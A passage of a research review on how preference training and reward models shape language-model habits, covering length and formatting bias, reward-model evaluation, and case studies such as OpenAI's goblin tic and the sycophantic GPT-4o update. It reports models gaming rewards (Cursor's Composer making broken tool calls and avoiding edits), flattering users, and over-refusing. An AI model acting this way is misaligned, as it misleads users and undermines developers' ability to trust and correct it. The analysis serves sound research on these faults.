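A later experiment by Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, did measure a formatting habit. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on answers with different numbers of bold section headings, then counted the headings in the answers it wrote after training.

| Training | Headings in chosen answers | Headings in rejected answers | Average headings afterwards |
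|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

Fine-tuning on answers with three headings moved the model towards writing three headings. DPO that preferred answers with three headings over answers with two produced a model that turned almost every word into a heading. DPO with no difference between the answers changed almost nothing, so the algorithm didn't create the habit by itself. It amplified a consistent difference in the data far beyond any training example. Real preference data are less consistent, but the experiment makes it more plausible that differences of a few percent in length could have doubled the length of answers in the DPO study by Park and colleagues.

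Geng and colleagues conclude that a policy can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than its own. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, without using a judge to compare them. Across 11 benchmarks, the resulting model matched the one produced by Tülu 3's own preference training, which used GPT-4o as the judge.

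Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found a problem with this recipe. If one model always writes the chosen answers and another always writes the rejected ones, any difference in their habits will predict the label. Suppose the first model uses a feature in a share p of its answers and the second in a share q. Guessing from that feature alone, and tossing a coin when both answers have it or neither does, will be right with probability

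½ + ½ · |p − q|

If the larger model uses bullets in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullets alone predict 75% of the labels. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the gap stays the same. An overall gap of zero can hide gaps within subjects. The larger model might use bullets 40 percentage points more often in mathematics and 40 points less often in chat, and bullets would then predict 70% of the labels within each subject.

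Curci and colleagues kept the prompts and DPO fixed and changed only which models wrote the answers. Preference data from many models, ranked by an AI judge, improved all six of the language models they trained. Data from a single pair of Qwen models made half of them worse and improved the others little or not at all. Data from other pairs also did worse than the data from many models. For a small OLMo model, the many-model data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 points on average.

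This comparison removed both the judge and the variety of writers, so either could explain the loss. Curci and colleagues then added more writers without bringing back the judge, and most of the models recovered part of the loss. They attribute the loss to the policies learning the writers' habits instead of quality. As evidence, they report that style alone could separate chosen from rejected answers and that the policies fitted the single-pair labels unusually well. A more direct test would be to count lists and measure length in the trained policies' answers, as Geng and colleagues did with headings.

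### Changing only how training treats length

Penalising length stopped PPO from learning in two of the three settings in 2023, but later versions have worked better. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A version that rescales the rewards within each group of answers kept the average at 1,178, and the model's score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. So a policy can improve a great deal without writing longer answers, at least as scored by that benchmark's judge.

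Penalizing length can introduce new faults, though, and measuring only length would miss them. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens, using four random seeds per setting. The penalties shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change.

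Corrections to DPO have had uneven results. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), the length penalty from Park and colleagues reduced the average answer length only from 1,709 to 1,613 over several rounds of online training. In *BA-DPO* (2026), the same penalty removed 77% to 89% of the length that ordinary DPO had added, but the policy then favoured the shorter answer in pairs where length differed. The first study sampled new answers in every round and the second used a fixed set of human labels, which may explain some of the difference.

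### Judges, model size and missing combinations

Researchers often use AI judges to check whether shorter answers are worse, but those judges may themselves favor longer answers. In the larger-scale tests in *BA-DPO*, the judge gave higher scores to methods with longer answers, from 4.9 for the reference model to 6.7 for the wordiest variant. The proposed method scored 6.1 and ordinary DPO scored 6.5, and the paper acknowledges that it can't separate this difference from the effect of the proposed method's shorter answers. The formatting experiments have a similar problem. The online DPO policy that used so much bold text also raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.2% to 33.1%. That win rate is corrected for length but not for bold text, and the judge was a version of GPT-4, which had preferred bold text in almost nine pairs out of ten.

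The policies in these experiments were also small, mostly between 1 and 13 billion parameters. Larger reward models may be harder to exploit, as the results on β suggest, but nobody has repeated the full sequence from labels to policy on a model the size of a leading commercial assistant.

Very few studies train every combination of dataset, reward model and algorithm, mostly because of the cost. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports that its reinforcement learning runs were too long and expensive to test every choice of data and algorithm. One full run for a 7-billion-parameter model initially took about 15 days. The team instead compared datasets in short runs and tested changes to the algorithm mainly on mathematics. Their final method averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, to avoid the length bias in GRPO, and drops the KL penalty, but they adopted these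 changes together with several others.

Testing every combination of dataset, reward model training method and algorithm would be feasible at the scale of the 2023 experiments. Three datasets, two training methods, two algorithms and three random seeds would make 36 policies. *A Long Way to Go* reports 32 GPU-hours for each PPO run. At that rate, the 36 policies would take about 1,150 GPU-hours, or four days on the 12 GPUs its researchers had, plus the time to train the reward models.

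## How have developers traced unwanted habits in deployed models?

Researchers working with small models can change one stage of training at a time, but a developer who notices a strange habit in a product has to work backwards from the finished model, often after changing several things at once. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually detailed public account of such a search. It explains why ChatGPT kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors.

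### From a word count to a reward

OpenAI started checking GPT-5.1 for verbal tics in November 2025, after the model launched and users complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not alarm anyone at the time.

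Mentions of "goblin" rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time the team noticed their main source. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. An internet trend would have spread more evenly, so the investigators looked at how they had built the personality.

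The personality's system prompt, a standing instruction that the user doesn't see, told the model to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. That might bring out goblins in any model. But mentions had grown from one release to the next, which made the investigators suspect that training was amplifying them. (Giving the same prompt to a model from before the personality training would have been a more direct test.)

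They then examined answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

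### What the audit settled

Both groups of answers came from the same tasks, so the difference in reward can't be just because some tasks call for goblins. The higher scores are enough to explain why training made goblins more common.

The audit did not establish that the reward favoured the words themselves. Suppose a reward gives one point to any playful answer and nothing extra for mentioning a goblin. If half the answers are playful, and half of those mention a goblin, the goblin answers average 1 point and the rest average 0.33. Replacing each goblin with something duller and scoring the answer again, as in a test with counterfactual pairs, would show whether the reward favoured the word or the playfulness. OpenAI concludes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", which is a slightly stronger claim than its published comparison supports.

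The distinction affects the repair, because if the reward favoured whimsy in general, a model penalised for the word "goblin" could still pick up another tic. The investigators later found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The habit was therefore wider than the two words in the audit.

The strength of the 76.2% figure is also hard to judge, because OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the differences in reward. The figure could mean 16 datasets out of 21 or 160 out of 210, which would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the reward signal came from a reward model trained on comparisons or from a language model following written instructions. It therefore traces the preference for creatures to the reward but no further, and the preference could have come from labels,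 the training of a reward model or the wording of an instruction.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers without it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It takes this as evidence that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. A second cause acting on both kinds of answer, such as another reward that favored goblins, would also produce this pattern. A training run without the Nerdy reward would help distinguish the two explanations, because mentions should not rise in either setting if transfer was the cause.

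Reusing a model's answers as training data may have reinforced the habit. When training rewards a style that includes a tic, the model writes the tic more often. If developers then use some of its answers for supervised fine-tuning, the model becomes even more likely to produce the tic. The investigators found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. These examples could have contributed to such a feedback loop, but nobody has measured how much the loop added to the habit.

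Such a loop could turn a small effect into a large one. If each round of training doubles the odds that a response mentions a goblin, and each new model starts with the habits of the last, three rounds multiply the odds by eight. The loop also makes the cause harder to find, because the next starting model learns the habit from goblins in the fine-tuning data. A developer who tested only the latest reward model might correctly conclude that it didn't cause the habit, but miss that an earlier one did.

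### Several repairs at once

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 and attributes a drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking's creature mentions to that decision. The drop is evidence of the prompt's effect, since retiring a personality doesn't retrain the model. For later training, the company removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the data. Doing both is a sensible way to remove the habit, but it leaves their separate effects unknown.

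GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Removing the prompt was evidently not enough to keep the habit out of a new model, though the increase could have come from the reward, the reused answers or both. OpenAI added a stopgap instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction banned talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request.

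### The GPT-4o update

A year earlier, OpenAI had to explain a more serious habit. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and the company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

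OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including ones intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

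Changing the weights on reward signals can reverse a preference even if the signals stay the same. For example, the primary signal might score a flattering answer one point below a candid one, while the user-feedback signal scores it two points above.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user feedback | Flattering answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −1.0 |
| 80% | 20% | −0.4 |
| 60% | 40% | +0.2 |

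The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a limit of testing reward models one at a time. The primary signal would get the same result in all three rows, so a developer would have to test the weighted total that the policy trains on to catch the reversal.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, a live comparison with the existing model, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and none of the evaluations used for launch decisions measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response and later called this the wrong decision.

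The A/B test was a weak check on this fault. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was judging the update partly by the kind of feedback it had just begun to reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, the same bias raises both the reward and the test result. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the people who had noticed something odd.

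### How firm was each diagnosis?

OpenAI said, in what it called an early assessment, that each change "may have played a part" in the sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The two posts also leave some doubt about how new the feedback signal was. The first describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of how the company teaches its models, while the second says this update added a reward based on them. Willison took the update to be the first such use of the ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, did too, and he considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

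The evidence about the goblins is much stronger than the evidence about GPT-4o's sycophancy. The investigators could count mentions of goblins with a text search, trace most of them to one personality, and compare the rewards for answers with and without them. OpenAI published no rate of sycophancy or reward scores for GPT-4o. The timing and the rollback link the sycophancy to the update, but the update contained several changes and the rollback reversed them all, so this evidence doesn't show which change was responsible.

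OpenAI could have scored agreeing and correcting answers to the same prompts with both the old and the new mix of rewards, to see whether the total reward had shifted towards agreement. This would have taken more work than counting mentions of goblins, because someone has to judge whether the user is wrong and whether the answer gives in. Even a clear result wouldn't have shown how much the reward contributed compared with memory or newer data. The most direct test would be to retrain each model with only the suspected reward changed, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this for either.

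### Causes in rules, labels and missing data

Some causes are easier to establish because a developer can read the faulty rule. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two unwanted habits in Composer, a coding model made by Cursor. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model as often as every five hours.

Composer calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. It began to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers had been discarding examples with broken calls, so those examples never received a negative reward. If success earns one point and failure loses one, a real attempt at a task the model would complete 20% of the time earns −0.6 points on average, while a broken call earns zero. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

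Composer also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell sharply until the developers noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward function. Both problems came from how the developers had turned events into rewards, and a better learned reward model would not have helped.

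Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live users makes this kind of exploitation harder to hide, because people trying to get work done will notice it. That seems right for broken tool calls, but the GPT-4o update is a counterexample for flattery, since the users who tested it liked it.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic traces another habit to wrong labels. During training, the model's reasoning sometimes switched back and forth between two answers. On one geometry problem, it repeatedly worked out that an area was 24 square centimetres and then gave 48, the wrong answer that the training label rewarded. Anthropic found that an internal feature promoting "48" was active while the model was still reading the problem, which suggests that the model had memorised the wrong answer. The researchers often saw this switching on mislabelled problems and did not see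 it in ordinary pilot use. Comparing how often it occurs on mislabelled and correctly labelled problems would make the link firmer.

An early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the cause was training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not, and they later found such examples in the data. *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's summary of the method they used to interpret the model's internal activity, says that these examples caused the habit. Finding them supports that conclusion, but retraining without them would be a stronger test.

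Missing data can also cause a fault, which a search for bad labels won't find. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes Anthropic's account of early Claude 4 models that obeyed harmful system prompts, for example by acting as a shopping assistant for illegal drugs. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing such prompts. It did not think this was the only cause, and it needed several kinds of training changes to reduce the problem.

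### What can outsiders check?

Outsiders can often see a habit without being able to find its source. The Indian Express's *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* describes users noticing GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins and joking about them online before OpenAI explained where they came from. The explanation appeared a day after Codex's instruction about goblins became public, according to Mint's *Explained*. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, so anyone could measure how much the instruction suppresses the habit. Outsiders still could not check the 76.2%, because that requires the reward signal and the answers from training.

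Outside auditors can roughly estimate how common some habits are from public conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took earlier conversations with ChatGPT and had newer models write the next answer. Their estimates of how often a model would misbehave after release were off by an average factor of 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private conversations, and 2.44 when they used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Auditors cannot tell from such estimates whether a reward model, a label or a reused answer caused the behaviour.

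To test a diagnosis like the one for the goblins, an outsider would need to submit their own texts to the reward model and see the scores. A developer could allow this without releasing the model's weights, and it would be enough for tests with counterfactual pairs. For an update like GPT-4o's, the outsider would also need to know how the developer weighted the different rewards before and after the change.

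## How well do tests of the reward model predict the trained model's behaviour?

If an outsider could query a company's reward model and found that it favoured padding, would the trained model write longer answers? Developers face a similar question when they choose a reward model by its accuracy on pairs of answers, hoping that a more accurate one will train a better policy. Most of the evidence concerns accuracy, because researchers have compared it with how well trained policies perform more often than they have traced a particular bias from the reward model to the policy.

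### Accuracy and the policies that follow

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each reward model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs. They optimised the same Llama model against every reward model, once with best-of-n sampling and once with PPO without a KL penalty.

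For each pair they measured how much of the possible improvement the copy delivered:

share of gain = (gold score after training on the copy − gold score at the start) / (gold score after training on the gold model − gold score at the start)

If training on the gold model adds 2 points and training on the copy adds 1.5, the copy delivers 75% of the gain. The researchers then checked whether more accurate copies delivered a larger share.

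| Rank correlation with accuracy | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The Kendall figures imply that, of two copies of the reward model, the more accurate one would produce the better policy about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% with PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for best-of-n. But a developer who used accuracy to choose between two copies before a PPO run would pick the worse one about one time in four.

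The experiment probably makes accuracy look like a better predictor than it is. All ten reward models came from the same language model, so the gold standard would share any bias they had in common, and the comparison couldn't detect it. The accuracy test also used the same prompts as the policies. When the researchers paraphrased a growing share of the test prompts, the correlation between accuracy and results under PPO steadily weakened. Accuracy on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with mathematics results under best-of-n, but only 0.15 under PPO, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects the others.

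Testing the reward model on answers from the model that the developer is about to train didn't consistently improve predictions. With answers from the starting Llama model, the Spearman correlation was 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO, compared with 0.75 and 0.61 for RewardBench's original mixture of answers.

The quality of the answers mattered more. Pairing a middling answer with a poor one gave the best predictions for best-of-n, while pairing a good answer with a middling one worked better for PPO. PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model ranks good answers for more of the training. Testing five answers per prompt instead of two improved the predictions by only about 0.02 to 0.05.

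### Equal accuracy, unequal policies

Accuracy would be a good guide if a reward model's errors were random. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Wen and colleagues work out numerically what accuracy then implies about over-optimisation. Their equations reduce to

real share of a high score = sin²(π · (accuracy − ½))

The share of a gain in score that reflects a real gain in quality is about 10% when the reward model's accuracy is 60%, 50% when it is 75%, and 90% when it is 90%. At 75% accuracy, selected answers that score 2 points above average should be about 1 point above average in true quality. Choosing answers with even higher scores would improve quality by less than the scores suggest, but it wouldn't make the answers worse.

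Not all of the actual reward models followed this curve. As best-of-n selection got stronger, the gold score hardly fell with one gold standard, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every copy, although the copies had similar accuracy. Independent noise of this kind can't explain such a decline.

Accuracy doesn't show whether a reward model has a length bias that a policy could exploit. For example, two reward models could each have 75% accuracy, with one making its mistakes at random and the other always erring in favour of the longer answer. A policy could exploit every one of the second model's mistakes by writing more, but no change of style would let it exploit the random ones. A developer concerned about verbosity should therefore strongly prefer the first model.

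### Can a more accurate reward model train a worse policy?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models trained the best policies. They trained reward models for the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers to factual questions, stopping at different points to vary the accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models. On all three tasks, the highest-scoring policies came from reward models in the middle of the accuracy range.

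Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting, but this is hard to establish because they scored the policies with three other reward models. Those models had accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%, barely better than the best ones under test, so a policy could win with responses that they wrongly scored highly.

The best result could also have fallen in the middle of the range by chance. The researchers looked for it across many combinations of reward-model accuracy and training length. If the results are noisy, the highest one will probably be in the middle because most of the combinations are there. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show whether the peak stays in place.

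The Tülu 2 experiments by Ivison and colleagues showed a similar reversal among four reward models. As *Reward Bias Substitution* points out, the policy trained on the reward model with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) had the lowest average score, while the policy trained on one that scored 73.6 had the highest. But the policies' averages were only 1.2 points apart, and each came from a single run.

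A policy can also improve when the reward model's accuracy barely changes. In an experiment by Shen, Chen and colleagues, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, extra training to make a reward model more consistent changed its accuracy by at most one point, but human raters found the resulting policy more useful, by 57.8% to 50.9%.

Scores on other benchmarks correlate better with the performance of trained policies. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results of best-of-n sampling well. With PPO, a high score did not always lead to a good policy when the reward model and the policy were built from different starting models. Huo and colleagues report a strong correlation between MRMBench scores and the quality of trained models. RM-Bench also compares its scores with the performance of PPO policies, but for only four reward models. With four, a correlation has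 to exceed 0.95 to pass the usual test for statistical significance.

### A perfect ranking can teach slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be nearly useless for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this problem to low reward variance, which means that the answers the policy is likely to write get similar scores. For a given prompt, reward variance is half the average squared difference in reward between two answers drawn from the policy.

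Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Fair | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Bad | −1.00 | 0.20 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B prefers the bad answer to the fair one, so its accuracy is only 67%.

Suppose a policy writes the good answer half the time and the fair one the other half. Model A scores them 0.01 points apart and model B scores them a full point apart, so the reward variance is 0.000025 with model A and 0.25 with model B. In the simplest kind of training, the first step towards the good answer is a hundred times larger with model B. Model B's mistake about the bad answer does no harm because this policy never writes that answer.

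For a weaker policy that writes the fair answer half the time and the bad one half the time, model A is the better teacher instead. It scores the fair answer 1.5 points higher than the bad one, while model B pushes the policy towards the bad answer. The better teacher therefore depends on the policy, so a leaderboard that ignores the policy can't show which reward model to use.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

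(reward variance)^(−1/3)

when the other conditions stay the same. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. That result is about the existence of such reward models, and an almost wholly inaccurate one succeeds only if it happens to be right about the answers that matter to the policy.

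The proofs assume exact gradients and very small training steps. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate reward models also assumes that the policy can adjust the probability of each answer separately, which a language model can't do. The researchers report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. In some experiments, training on a learned reward with higher variance worked better than training on the true reward. In the example above, GRPO would give models A and B the same first step because it divides by the standard deviation, but the researchers say their conclusions also hold for GRPO.

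This may help explain the results from T5. For relevance, the reward model that trained the best policy gave more varied scores than the most accurate one did. For factuality, though, its scores varied less, so variance can't explain the whole pattern.

A reward model's preference for bullet points can change a policy only if the policy writes both bulleted and plain answers to the same prompt. To look for the source of a habit, a tester can therefore sample several answers to each prompt from the policy and measure how much of the variation in reward is associated with the feature. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the within-prompt correlation between reward and length on general instructions was about 0.13, so a linear relationship with length would account for less than 2% of the variance in scores among answers to the same prompt.

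### A correction that passed one test and failed another

Differences between the test data and the policy's answers matter even more when a developer tries to repair a reward model. A repair can look successful on the fixed set of prompts and answers used for testing but fail on the answers that the policy writes after training. *Reward Bias Substitution* calls the first set the "audit distribution" and the second the "policy-induced distribution".

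The researchers showed this with a published correction for length bias, which fits a smooth curve of reward against length across all the answers and subtracts the curve from the scores. They applied it to the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested, using prompts from AlpacaEval. The average size of the overall correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so by that measure the bias had almost disappeared.

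But a policy chooses among answers to the same prompt, as best-of-n sampling does. The table shows the correlation within prompts and the length-adjusted win rate of the answers best-of-n selected with the correction against those it selected without it.

| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
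| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

Among answers to the same prompt, the correction left all four newer reward models favouring shorter ones, and for three of them the new bias was larger than the old one. This bias didn't show in the overall correlation because that also reflects differences between prompts. The correction also made the answers that AllenAI's model selected on mathematics problems less accurate (67.9%, down from 71.5%).

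The effects on AlpacaEval were small and didn't closely follow the correlations. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended with the strongest bias towards short answers but also the best win rate. The linear-probe correction by Fein and colleagues did better. It brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five reward models and improved the win rate for four, but lowered it to 46.2% for AllenAI's model.

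### One test result, four possible outcomes

A better statistic would have caught the failure of the length correction. *Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that some failures cannot be detected by any statistic computed on a fixed test set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it.

The proof uses an imaginary case in which each answer has a quality and two other features, all measured in standard deviations. The two features are unnamed in the proof, but they can be read as length and expressed confidence, the example in the rest of the paper. People care only about quality, but the reward model's score is the sum of all three. A developer repairs the reward model by subtracting length from the score. In the test set the three properties are unrelated, and the repair works exactly as intended.

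The developer might use this reward model with any of four starting policies, which differ only in how the three properties correlate across their answers. According to the covariance result for ideal training, subtracting length from the reward changes the average of any other feature by −1/β times its covariance with length. The outcomes below use β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
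|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Each change is the difference between a policy trained on the repaired reward and one trained on the original. Every row uses the same reward model, repair and test set, so the test results are also the same. Whether the repair helps or harms depends only on the starting policy.

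The paper counts any change in another irrelevant feature as bias substitution when quality fails to improve, which is broader than the name suggests. In the third row, expressed confidence falls, which many developers would welcome. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5 instead, confidence would rise by the same amount and the proof would still hold.

The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the objective and that the rewards are bounded, so the researchers cut off the extremes of their normal distributions. The proof also requires the test answers to differ from those the starting policy writes. If a tester uses the starting policy's own answers and knows β, they can estimate what the trained policy would do by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). This works poorly when the trained policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes, because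 the sample will contain few or none of them.

The theorem shows only that one test result can be compatible with four outcomes. It doesn't show how often each occurs in practice, and most repairs might turn out well. A second theorem shows that a developer can tell the four outcomes apart by measuring quality and the irrelevant features in both trained policies' answers. This follows almost directly, because the outcomes are defined by those measurements. Applying the second theorem requires a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of irrelevant features, and developers seldom have either.

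### Shorter answers and worse calibration

The researchers' main evidence that a repair can cause a new fault in real training is the GRPO experiment described earlier, in which they penalised a small Llama model for the length of its responses. The table lists each penalty, in points per 100 tokens, with its results.

| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
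| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the larger penalty a success. The model's confidence also became less informative. The chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% without a penalty to 65% with the larger penalty.

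Most of the damage came from lost accuracy. The policy's confidence rose by 4 percentage points, while its accuracy on open-ended questions fell by 15. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the 41% runs from 29% to 52%. The changes in accuracy and confidence under the smaller penalty could be due to chance.

The researchers' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models already score hedged answers lower, as Fein and colleagues found. But the researchers didn't test whether the reward model favoured confident answers from these particular policies, or whether the policies refused more questions. A similarly strong penalty on an unrelated feature would show whether the pressure to be brief caused the damage. The experiment also covers only one policy model, one reward model and one set of prompts.

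Sycophancy showed no clear change in the GRPO experiment, although it might have been expected to increase as well. The researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong, according to other users. Answers that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt, so a penalty on length should favour endorsement. There may have been little room for an increase, because the starting model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers when a user questioned them.

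Miao, Zhang and colleagues, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a different side effect when they used the same kind of length penalty with PPO on three other language models. Their policy's win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining fault seemed to be over-cautious refusals. They gave examples of these refusals but didn't compare refusal rates with those of a policy trained without the penalty.

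### What have published repairs measured?

The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough to rule out bias substitution.

- Five had at least one setting in which true quality fell, though for two of these the evidence comes from the new best-of-n tests.
- Twelve reported that the trained policy improved, but not how the other irrelevant features changed.
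- Thirteen didn't measure the quality of a trained policy at all.

None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's answers, although a length penalty seems especially likely to change it.

The survey found little evidence that these repairs work, but it doesn't show that they fail. Some of the twelve may have had no side effects, and one work counts among the five even though its correction helped four of five reward models. The survey's standard is also strict. A developer might accept a small change in formatting for more accurate answers, but the survey would still class that repair as an improvement with a side effect.

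### Finding a fault and certifying a repair

The theorem limits what a fixed test can show about a repair, but it affects tests for faults less. If a reward model scores a padded answer 0.4 points above the same answer without padding, it favours padding on that pair, whatever policy the developer trains. The developer can look for the same preference in the labels, in the language model the reward model was built from and in other reward models, without knowing how a policy will behave.

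Whether a reward model's preference for long answers affects the trained policy depends partly on the starting policy. If the starting policy's long answers tend to contain mistakes that the reward model detects, they may score lower overall despite the bonus for length. A bias found in the reward model is therefore a possible cause of the trained policy's habit, but the developer still has to show that it caused the habit.

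A test that finds no bias is easier to misread, because training can still increase a feature that the reward model ignores. In the imaginary case, the repaired reward model gives no points for length. But suppose that length has a correlation of 0.5 with confidence in the starting policy's answers and is unrelated to quality. The reward for confidence will then make answers half a standard deviation longer when β is 1. A developer who saw longer answers, despite a reward model that ignores length, might blame the training algorithm. A similar indirect link may explain why lists became more common under Zhang and colleagues' neutral baseline reward model.

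A counterfactual test with a neutral result can show that the reward model doesn't reward length directly, at least on the kind of answers tested. But the reward model could still cause longer answers if the longer answers that the policy writes tend to score higher for some other reason, so the developer has to check for that too.

### Testing closer to the policy

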